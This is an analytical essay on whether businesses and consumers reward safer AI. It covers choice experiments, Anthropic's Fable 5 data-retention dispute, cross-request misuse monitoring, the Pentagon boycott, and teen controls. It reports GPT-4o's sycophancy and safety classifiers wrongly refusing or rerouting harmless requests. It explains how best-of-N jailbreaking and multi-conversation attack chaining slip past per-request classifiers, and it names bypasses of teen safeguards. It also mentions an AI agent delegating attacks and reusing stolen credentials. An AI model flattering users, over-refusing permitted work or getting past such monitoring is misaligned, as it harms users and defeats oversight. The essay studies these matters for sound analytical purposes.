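A buyer can sincerely call security very important and still choose among suppliers for other reasons. Suppose a hospital sets a minimum standard for handling patient records, finds that five suppliers meet it, and buys the most accurate of the five models. The hospital used security to exclude the other suppliers but not to choose among the five, so a supplier that went far beyond the minimum gained nothing from the extra security.

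Wang, Xu and colleagues found that companies increasingly buy AI models as they buy other software, with checklists and formal evaluations, and that interviewees heavily emphasized security. One executive told them that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". The executive said that price had become much more important, although safety could have become the deciding factor once most models performed well enough. IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026* advises companies to make governance and security prerequisites for wider use of AI. IBM sells tools for both, so it stands to gain if companies follow this advice.

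An entry requirement can still create a lot of demand. The first supplier to meet the hospital's standard wins work that the hospital had withheld from AI. The hospital keeps using AI for that work even after rivals catch up and the premium disappears, so safety can increase AI use even when it doesn't raise prices. A certificate may help a supplier show that it meets the standard, but it stops being an advantage once every supplier has one.

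Large companies seem to have become more comfortable with AI suppliers. According to Wang, Kahl and Xu, the share of these companies willing to get models directly from the developer, instead of through a cloud provider or another source, rose from about 40% in March 2024 to about 80% in their latest survey. Better data controls may be part of the reason. But the earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey found that companies typically went directly to developers because they wanted the newest models as soon as they came out.

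Trust can also come from capability. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said that reasoning models had sped up their adoption of AI. One reason they gave was greater trust, because the models were more accurate and could explain their answers. If "trust" mostly means that the model gets things right, a rise in trust is weak evidence that safety work caused it.

A lot of spending also avoids the formal checks. Tully and colleagues estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications starts with individual users instead of a central purchasing department. The share could be close to 40% if it includes employees who pay for tools like ChatGPT with their own cards. An employee who buys a subscription that way is unlikely to ask the company's security team first.

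Caution can even lose suppliers business. In finance and operations software, Tully and colleagues attribute 91% of the market for AI applications to startups. They argue that established suppliers such as Intuit face such high demands for accuracy that they release AI features slowly, which leaves room for faster rivals. This suggests that many buyers won't wait for the established suppliers, but it doesn't prove that they prefer less careful ones, because the sums are still small and Menlo has invested in one of the startups.

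### Making people choose between safety and price

A choice experiment gets around some of these problems by making people give something up. Researchers describe a product by a few features, including its price, and vary them from one option to the next. Each participant chooses between two or more options, usually with "none of these" as another choice, and repeats this several times. A statistical model then estimates how much weight people put on each feature. Dividing one weight by another turns it into money:

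**willingness to pay = weight on the feature / weight on a lower price**

In *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose between hypothetical health chatbots. Being right 100% of the time rather than 60% had a weight of 0.940 in their choices, and each yuan off the monthly fee had a weight of 0.095. The women would therefore pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) more a month for the more accurate chatbot.

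The women would pay only 0.8 yuan more for a chatbot that didn't collect their questions and answers in the background (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 2.7), so the true figure could be zero. The paper still recommends that designers focus on privacy protection, among other things. That may be good advice for ethical reasons, but the experiment gives little evidence that these women would pay for it.

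*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies, including this one, covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of those uses. In medicine, effectiveness is hard to separate from safety, because a wrong diagnosis can injure the patient who paid for it. The results are good evidence that people value protection from errors that would hurt them, but they don't show whether people would pay to protect anyone else.

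Most participants in these studies were members of the public. *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI* (Zia, Gardezi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on business buyers. In it, 771 certified crop advisers in North America chose between three AI tools that recommend when to plant, irrigate and harvest. The tools differed in cost, accuracy, precision and who owned the farm's data. About 45% of choices went to the cheapest tool, at no more than $4 per acre a year, and 10% to the most advanced one, at $60 to $80. Each extra percentage point of accuracy made the advisers about 4% more likely to adopt a tool.

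The experiment is less useful for measuring how much advisers valued data protection, because they never saw the same tool at the same price with different data terms. The mid-priced tool always gave the data to the company alone, and the expensive one always shared it with the user. The cheap tool had open data when it was free and shared data when it wasn't. A test of AI safety would need to vary the safeguard separately from everything else.

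It is also unclear whether people would spend what they say they would. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that choice experiments correctly predict more than 93% of choices, but Zia and colleagues warn that people may answer strategically or treat imaginary money too lightly.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using real money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants could earn $0.50 by completing a task with an AI tool, but first they had to bid for the chance to use it. A computer then drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much could use the tool, and they paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Their best strategy was to bid exactly what the tool was worth to them, since a lower bid could lose them the tool at a price they would have accepted, and a higher one could make them pay more than it was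 worth. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a similar method to measure what people would pay for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants.

*PRISM-X* tested personalisation, and the other experiment was about errors and reliance, but the method would work just as well for safety. Researchers could ask for bids on the same assistant with and without a given safeguard, and the difference would measure how much people would pay for the safeguard.

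*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI service, with an odds ratio of 1.52. That is equivalent to the difference between a 50% chance of being willing to pay and a chance of about 60%. Among those who would pay, trust had no significant link to the amount. These results fit the idea of safety as an entry requirement, but they show only a correlation, and people may trust AI more because they already find it useful.

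Two registered studies of consumers have not yet published results. *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026) is an experiment in which 2,310 students in six European countries choose between chatbot subscriptions that differ in price, accuracy, privacy and usage limits. *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, a US project due to run until the end of 2027, varies the provider, the assistant's capabilities and the price. Neither registration lists protection for third parties as a feature.

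Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which business buyers choose between general AI models that differ in price and safeguards. A good experiment would include one safeguard that protects the buyer, such as stricter controls on access to records, and another that protects strangers, such as a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. It would also vary the models' capability and how often they refuse harmless requests. Companies might pay extra for the first safeguard but want a discount for the second if it blocked some of their own work.

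### Comparing models that are equally capable

Researchers could also use real market data. They would collect prices, usage, capability scores and safety scores for many models, then estimate an equation such as

**log(use) = a + b × capability + d × safety + e × price + other factors**

The coefficient d measures how use differs between models with the same capability and price but different safety scores. If d is clearly positive, customers seem to favour safer models. If it is near zero, either customers don't care about safety or they can't tell which models are safer. The equation would estimate how much more a safer model sells for if price replaced use on the left side.

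No study appears to have isolated the effect of safety on which AI models businesses buy, and it would be difficult to do well. Only a few developers make the most capable models, and they differ in many other ways, including their sales teams, cloud partners and chip supply. Successful developers can also afford more safety work, so commercial success could lead to safer models rather than result from them. Comparing models from one developer removes some of these differences, but newer models may be both safer and more capable, which makes it hard to tell which improvement attracted buyers.

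A model can score well on many safety tests by refusing a lot of requests, including harmless ones that customers wanted it to answer. Unless researchers measure these false refusals separately, they might mistake customers' dislike of them for a dislike of safety. A higher price for a safer model also doesn't prove that customers value safety, because the developer may charge more to cover the expense of running the safeguards.

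### When one supplier's safety changes

The most convincing evidence would come from a supplier that changed a safeguard and nothing else. Researchers would also need a similar group of customers who didn't get the change, because AI use is growing quickly anyway and a before-and-after comparison alone would be misleading.

Suppose a developer adds stronger protection for customer records to an existing model. It picks half of its business customers at random, gives them the protection, tells them about it and keeps the price the same. The other half get it six months later. The table shows invented figures for the average customer's monthly use, in millions of tokens, before the change and six months later.

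| Customers | This developer's models | Rivals' models | Total after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the protection | 100 → 120 | 50 → 60 | 180 |
| With it, if they switch from rivals | 100 → 130 | 50 → 50 | 180 |
| With it, if they find new uses for AI | 100 → 130 | 50 → 60 | 190 |
| With it, if it has no effect | 100 → 120 | 50 → 60 | 180 |

Suppose customers with a safeguard raise their use of a developer's model from 100 to 130 tokens, while customers without it also use 20% more. The safeguard then accounts for only 10 of the extra 30 tokens, so the developer would be wrong to say that it increased sales by 30%. If customers used 10 fewer tokens from rivals than they otherwise would have, the safeguard helped the developer but didn't increase total demand. If they still used the 60 tokens from rivals that they would have used without the safeguard, their total use is 190 tokens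 instead of 180, and this safeguard increased demand by nearly 6%.

The developer could test the price claim by charging some of the protected customers 5% more. If those customers still used more than 120 million tokens, the protection would be worth at least the extra 5% to them. If they used fewer than 120 million, it would seem to be worth less than that.

The test would need to run long enough for customers to respond. A company may take months to review a new safeguard and approve another use, so an effect that is missing after six weeks might appear after a year. The developer would also need data on its customers' spending with rivals, which its own records don't include.

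No developer seems to have published such a test. Safety changes usually arrive with other changes. Fable 5, for example, was a more capable model that also came with new safeguards and new data terms.

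## What happened when Fable 5's safeguards clashed with customers' privacy terms?

Fable 5's data terms still come closer to a test of how safety affects demand than most safety changes do, because Anthropic tightened them in June 2026 and began to loosen them less than three months later. The change affected customers with zero data retention contracts, under which the AI provider does not store their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic now wanted to store both, so these customers had to choose between their privacy terms and the company's most capable public model.

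### The June rules

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Classifiers sent some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice when this happened. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic said the classifiers rerouted requests in under 5% of sessions and would sometimes reroute harmless ones.

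The next version gives some idea of how much performance customers lose to rerouting. Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. The safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about a twelfth, probably because some of the tasks looked like hacking. Customers whose work doesn't involve security would lose much less.

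Fable 5's 30-day storage rule covered every request and answer. Forrester reports that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Anthropic did limit what its staff could do with the data. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says employees can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in some cases, such as when an automated system flags the content, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic also promised not to train models on the data. It deletes most conversations after 30 days but can keep flagged ones for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

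### Why monitoring seemed to need stored data

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time is vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

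A developer could catch that attack without storing any text by counting the requests it has blocked from an account. But counting doesn't help when every request looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software and then, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from an honest engineer, and only someone who has both can see the plan.

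Stolen passwords raise a similar problem. A thief who logs in as a bank's employee looks like that employee until a monitoring system compares the new activity with the employee's earlier activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September. In it, an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

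Someone has to keep the text for a while to catch attacks like these, but it doesn't have to be the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic later built systems based on that idea.

### How customers responded

The best-known reaction came from Microsoft. On 10 June, Reuters relayed a report by The Verge, which cited unnamed sources, that Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information and was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers assessed the retention rule. Free Press Journal points out that Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its own business customers. The report is decent evidence that the rule delayed use at one very large company, but weaker evidence of lost sales, since the lawyers had only just started their review.

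*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms have been unable to adopt the models because storing the data would violate rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This claim is probably too strong, because the regulation lets a supplier store personal data for a legitimate purpose under a suitable contract.

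Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a more convincing account. Customers told the company that trusting another supplier with their data meant notifying all of their own customers and updating contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A company could still buy the newer model, but these requirements are easily enough trouble to keep it on an older one.

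Older models were a good alternative, because the rule covered only Fable and Mythos. By the end of August, customers could use Claude Opus 5 under their existing privacy terms, and it scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 42.0% for Fable 5. A bank that turned down Fable 5 could stay with Anthropic and, for some coding work, get a better model. Anthropic probably lost much less revenue than you might expect from the number of companies that declined Fable 5.

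Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

### OpenAI keeps zero retention

OpenAI didn't follow. On 19 August, about a week after Anthropic's risk report, it promised to keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains how it should work:

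1. Automated checks judge each request on its own, as they did before.
2. The request and answer go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to hold them on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.
3. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests.
4. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only what type of activity it was and how severe.
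5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can show it the conversation in order to appeal, but doesn't have to.

Suspected images of child sexual abuse are an exception. OpenAI keeps those for human review because US law requires it to report them.

OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. By November, its developer documentation listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option, and the company had written a technical white paper. Customers who choose the option must set up their own storage.

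OpenAI's promise has limits too. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after warning them in writing. It would then keep their conversations in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. It could also let staff read content flagged by its classifiers if it needed to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI keeps most developers' requests for up to 30 days anyway, so the two companies differed mainly over customers who had negotiated stricter terms.

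### Anthropic moves the data to the customer

The day after OpenAI's preview, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the retained data themselves (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. It said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers and had held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

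Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives. The text then goes into the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither the requests nor the answers. The customer's security team investigates each Safety Case.

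When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs these checks and the data stays within its systems. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. Storage should be cheap. A customer that spent $1 million a month on Fable 5.1's input tokens at the full price of $10 per million would send 100 billion tokens, or roughly 400 gigabytes of text. Storing that for a month would cost about $9 at a typical cloud price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Agents that reread long histories at the discounted rate of 25 cents per million tokens could produce 40 times as much text for the same money, but storing it would still cost less than $400.

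Staff are likely to cost far more than storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated company now has to find people to deal with the alerts. One full-time analyst would cost many times as much as the storage.

The system didn't arrive until late November, when Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that it had entered public beta. Support for Microsoft's Foundry platform was still to come.

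| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's keys | The customer |
| Who gets alerts | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets type and severity | The customer |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |
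| Extra cost to the customer | None for storage | Its own storage | Storage, data transfer and staff for alerts |
| Status in late 2026 | Still the default for Fable and Mythos | In OpenAI's documentation | Public beta |

### What the new systems leave open

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a promise to keep the data from employees is weaker than a promise to keep it from the company's systems. Software has to decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever it is stored, and the AI company writes that software.

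Engineers are working on ways to verify such promises. In his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data even from the people who run the machine. He combines it with remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which program is running. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Updates are difficult because each one replaces the program the customer agreed to trust.

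Popular AI makes the more basic complaint that Anthropic still requires a log, even though some customers wanted no copy to exist. A hacker can steal the log from the customer's cloud account, and a court can demand it.

Anthropic sends the alerts to the customer, which creates a different risk for people outside the transaction. This works well when an outsider has stolen an employee's password, since the customer wants to catch the thief, but if the customer is the attacker, it reviews the evidence against itself. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should keep most criminals out, and its live classifiers still apply. Even so, OpenAI's design looks better on this point because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it.

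### Did the new safeguard create demand?

Anthropic's announcement quotes one customer as saying that the safeguards allow it to use AI in parts of the business where it couldn't before. Taken literally, this means that the safeguards made new uses of AI possible for an actual buyer of a named product. But the quote dates from September, nearly three months before the public beta, so the customer was probably describing an expectation or an early trial.

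The comparison also depends on the starting point. Suppose a bank would give Fable 100 million tokens of work a month under zero retention. When Anthropic insists on storing the data, the bank uses Opus for 70 million tokens and leaves the rest to its staff. Once the bank can hold the data itself, it moves all 100 million to Fable. Fable's use has risen by 100 million tokens, but the bank's total use of AI has risen by only 30 million. Compared with a Fable 5 released under the old privacy terms, the bank's use of AI hasn't risen at all, because the new safeguard removed an obstacle that an earlier one had created.

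The monitoring could still create some demand of its own. Anthropic says companies already watch for misuse by insiders and want help doing the same for AI agents. A company that worried about an agent breaking into its databases might give agents more work if it could see such attempts. A good test would be to let customers choose freely between plain zero retention and the monitored version. Customers who cared only about privacy would pick the plain one, which needs no storage and no one to read alerts.

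Anthropic nearly ran half of that test. It let eligible customers use Fable with plain zero retention until the new system was ready, although *Covered Models* limits this mainly to customers' internal applications and lets Anthropic withdraw it. The arrangement gave up some safety. In August, Anthropic had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks", and from September it let some of its largest customers use Fable without it for months. Although these customers may well be low-risk, Anthropic had itself warned about thieves using enterprise customers' credentials.

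Competition probably influenced the timing more than the design. Anthropic can't have consulted more than 100 customers in the 13 days between OpenAI's preview and its own announcement, so the work must have started earlier. OpenAI's promise helps explain why Anthropic offered plain zero retention before its replacement was ready. Anthropic gave less to customers with less bargaining power. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

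The outcome partly supports Amodei's "race to the top" idea. Both companies now offer a way to look for attacks across many requests from customers who insist on zero retention. OpenAI, which checked those customers' requests only one at a time before June, adopted Anthropic's aim but rejected its method. If the new systems work, competition will have made the safeguard easier to sell while keeping most of the protection.

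### Separating retention from everything else

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the retention rule affected Fable's use or Anthropic's revenue, and coverage of the S-1 doesn't seem to include one either. Third-quarter revenue can't be used to estimate the effect because too much else changed.

The government's restriction is the biggest problem for a simple before-and-after comparison. Stan described the shutdown on 16 June, so Fable 5 had been on sale for a week at most when Anthropic disabled it for everyone. Anthropic called the episode "a misunderstanding", according to a headline in TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, and the model was back by August. A company that avoided Fable 5 in July might have disliked the data terms or been reluctant to build on a model that had just suddenly been disabled.

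Several other things changed with the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored input by 75%, which made typical work about 25% cheaper and some agent work up to 45% cheaper. Cybersecurity safeguards were triggered about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, partly because Anthropic now allowed customers to search for software flaws. Harmless elementary and medical questions triggered the biology safeguards 85% less often. The model also performed much better, scoring 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 42.0%. Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to launch Astra. If Fable's use jumped in September, any of these could be the reason.

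Anthropic could use its own records to separate most of these causes by comparing business customers with and without zero-retention contracts. The June rule changed nothing for customers who had never had zero retention, while the shutdown, the price cut and the better model affected both groups. Suppose Fable handled 40% of the Claude tokens used by ordinary business customers in July and 10% of those used by customers with zero-retention contracts, and that by October the figures were 45% and 40%. The gap would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5, and the new privacy terms would most likely explain much of that. Some of the narrowing would have happened anyway, because banks and hospitals usually take longer than other companies to approve a new model.

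## Do consumers reward safer AI products?

Consumers can delete an app in seconds and download a free rival, though they can't negotiate terms as a large bank can. In late February 2026, a public dispute over military uses of AI gave them a reason to switch.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, because that could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later.

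*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, while downloads fell 13%. Claude's US downloads roughly doubled over those two days, and the app reached first place in Apple's US store. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose by at least 25% on each day, so some people were willing to pay. This is the best evidence so far that consumers will reward a developer for a stand on safety, but the 295% figure greatly overstates the effect on ChatGPT.

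### A percentage without a base

A 295% rise means about four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, but Lee gives no number for either day. Suppose 50 million Americans have ChatGPT on their phones and 50,000 of them delete it on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would add 147,500 deletions, or about 0.3% of users. If 500,000 normally delete it each day, the same rise would add nearly 1.5 million, or about 3% of users.

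Daily usage figures are more informative. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% that Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. The fall in downloads only returned them to Thursday's level, because they had risen 14% on Friday.

The organised boycott was also small compared with ChatGPT's audience. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the group QuitGPT counted over 2.5 million people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users.

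Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, so if even 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%.

### What happened to both apps afterwards

ChatGPT returned to first place within about two weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD deal*. Its weekly users worldwide passed 1 billion in August and later reached about 1.2 billion. Claude grew much faster, but from a smaller base. The table combines figures from the June edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) and International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026).

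| Measure | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| US daily app users, January to May 2026 | Up 1,100% | Down 12% |
| Monthly app users, year to about June 2026 | Up 640% | Up 62% |
| Share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites | From under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026 | About two-thirds in January 2026, lower since |

Claude also kept many of its new users. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April and have stayed near 950 million a month since May. The share of new users who were still using Claude six months later rose from 25% to 45%.

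It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the dispute. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's US store in early February and entered the top ten after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* cites estimates that Claude had about 5 million daily app users at the start of February and 11.3 million on 2 March. The advertisements and the dispute both fell within those four weeks.

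The March edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) credits Claude's success mainly to a better product and to advertising for the app. Claude's churn, the rate at which users leave, had already fallen from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February. ChatGPT's share of US daily users had also already fallen, from 69.1% to 45.3% during 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining the most. Meta AI's monthly users rose 973% in the year to June, even faster than Claude's, although Meta took no comparable stand against the Pentagon.

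Few of Claude's new users seem to have given up ChatGPT. Apptopia found that the share of Claude's US app users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. The dispute may have introduced people to Claude, and they may have stayed because they found it useful. Total use of AI rose only if they used Claude for extra tasks rather than dividing the same tasks between two apps.

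### Safety, ethics or politics?

Anthropic's refusal affected what the military could do with Claude but didn't make the chatbot safer for someone who installed it in March. Anyone who installed it because of the refusal was rewarding the company's conduct rather than a safety feature.

Amodei gave a safety reason and an ethical one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes him saying that the best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he also said crossing Anthropic's red lines would go against American values.

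Politics also mattered. Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people leaving ChatGPT cited OpenAI president Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump group. QuitGPT began in early February, weeks before the Pentagon deal, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*.

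OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI's contract contained the same core limits Anthropic had wanted. Users who believed him had little reason to switch products over safety, though they might still have disliked the way OpenAI took its rival's place. Altman admitted the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Claude also reached first place in Apple's German App Store, as Knop notes in *After dispute with Pentagon*. Anthropic's promise about surveillance covered Americans, so German users weren't protecting themselves by downloading Claude. They may have admired the company's stand, disliked the US government or read about Claude in the news.

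App data can't separate these motives, though researchers could survey new users about their reasons or compare downloads in Republican and Democratic areas. Even so, this is a rare case in which consumers seem to have responded to how a developer treats people other than its customers. Claude has a free version, so responding cost them very little, but Anthropic lost government business over the same decision.

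### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, many ChatGPT users fought to keep GPT-4o, a model that critics considered unsafe. It was known for sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them even when that is bad for them. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

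OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 and hasn't brought it back, though it continued to offer the model to software developers. According to Entrepreneur, more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and OpenAI faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned the model.

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this understates its appeal because only subscribers could choose it. If the 0.1% refers to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, then 900,000 people chose it, or nearly 2% of OpenAI's roughly 50 million subscribers. If it refers to daily users, fewer people did.

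GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and some subscribers valued the older model for creative work, so the protest wasn't only about flattery. But it shows that users can become attached to the behaviour that critics think harms them. OpenAI responded by making later models warmer and more customisable. In the same notice, it promised to reduce "unnecessary refusals" and preachy answers, which suggests it was hearing more complaints about too much caution than too little.

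OpenAI also expected adults to want looser rules on sexual content. In October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would write erotica for age-verified users. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. In September, the feature still had no launch date.

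Customers don't seem to have asked OpenAI to drop its plan for an adult mode, so the decision is poor evidence that they want stricter rules. ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users without the mode, which more strongly suggests that a product can become popular even with strict rules.

### Looser chatbots and companions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is the closest thing to a mainstream "uncensored" product, with a "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails than ChatGPT. Apptopia estimates that Grok's share of US daily users rose from 12% to over 15% between August 2025 and February 2026, and that the average daily user's time in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22.

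Grok's growth has since stalled, according to International Business Times. Grok also gets users through Musk's social network, X, so its rise and stall are weak evidence about demand for loose rules. The overlap between Grok's and Claude's users nearly tripled from the start of the year to May, which suggests that people who like Grok don't necessarily avoid stricter products.

Companion apps, which let people talk to invented characters, provide clearer evidence that safeguards can reduce use. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites a US survey in which 52% of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI companions at least a few times a month. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion companies, restricted romantic conversations, filtered its characters and told users how long they had been in the app. Use by under-18s then fell noticeably (Dataconomy, 2025), although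 some may have left for other reasons.

In November 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, its main product, as a safety measure. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, having faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that compute made up 45% of the company's costs and that its advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months.

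Character.AI therefore had trouble covering its costs even as advertisers spent more. The lawsuits added to this burden and put the company under pressure that had not come from its users. Many teenagers were upset to lose the chatbots.

### Controls that parents want

Parents may want safeguards that their children would rather avoid. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and turns it on for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings, and families can set quiet hours when it is unavailable (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Parents who link their accounts can get alerts about possible self-harm or eating disorders without reading the conversations. Teenagers can disconnect a parent's account, but the parent finds out, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How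 ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

Teenagers are enrolled in this version automatically, so their number is little evidence of whether they want it. According to OpenAI's first report on teen use, described in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. But teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, so many of those chats would probably have ended soon anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random group and comparing that group with the rest.

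Teenagers who dislike the controls can often get round them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers could escape parent-set study hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a chat. Accounts registered to adults never moved to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13.

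The alerts also failed in the institute's tests, where no parent account received one after testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active, but the institute said some accounts had been linked for long enough.

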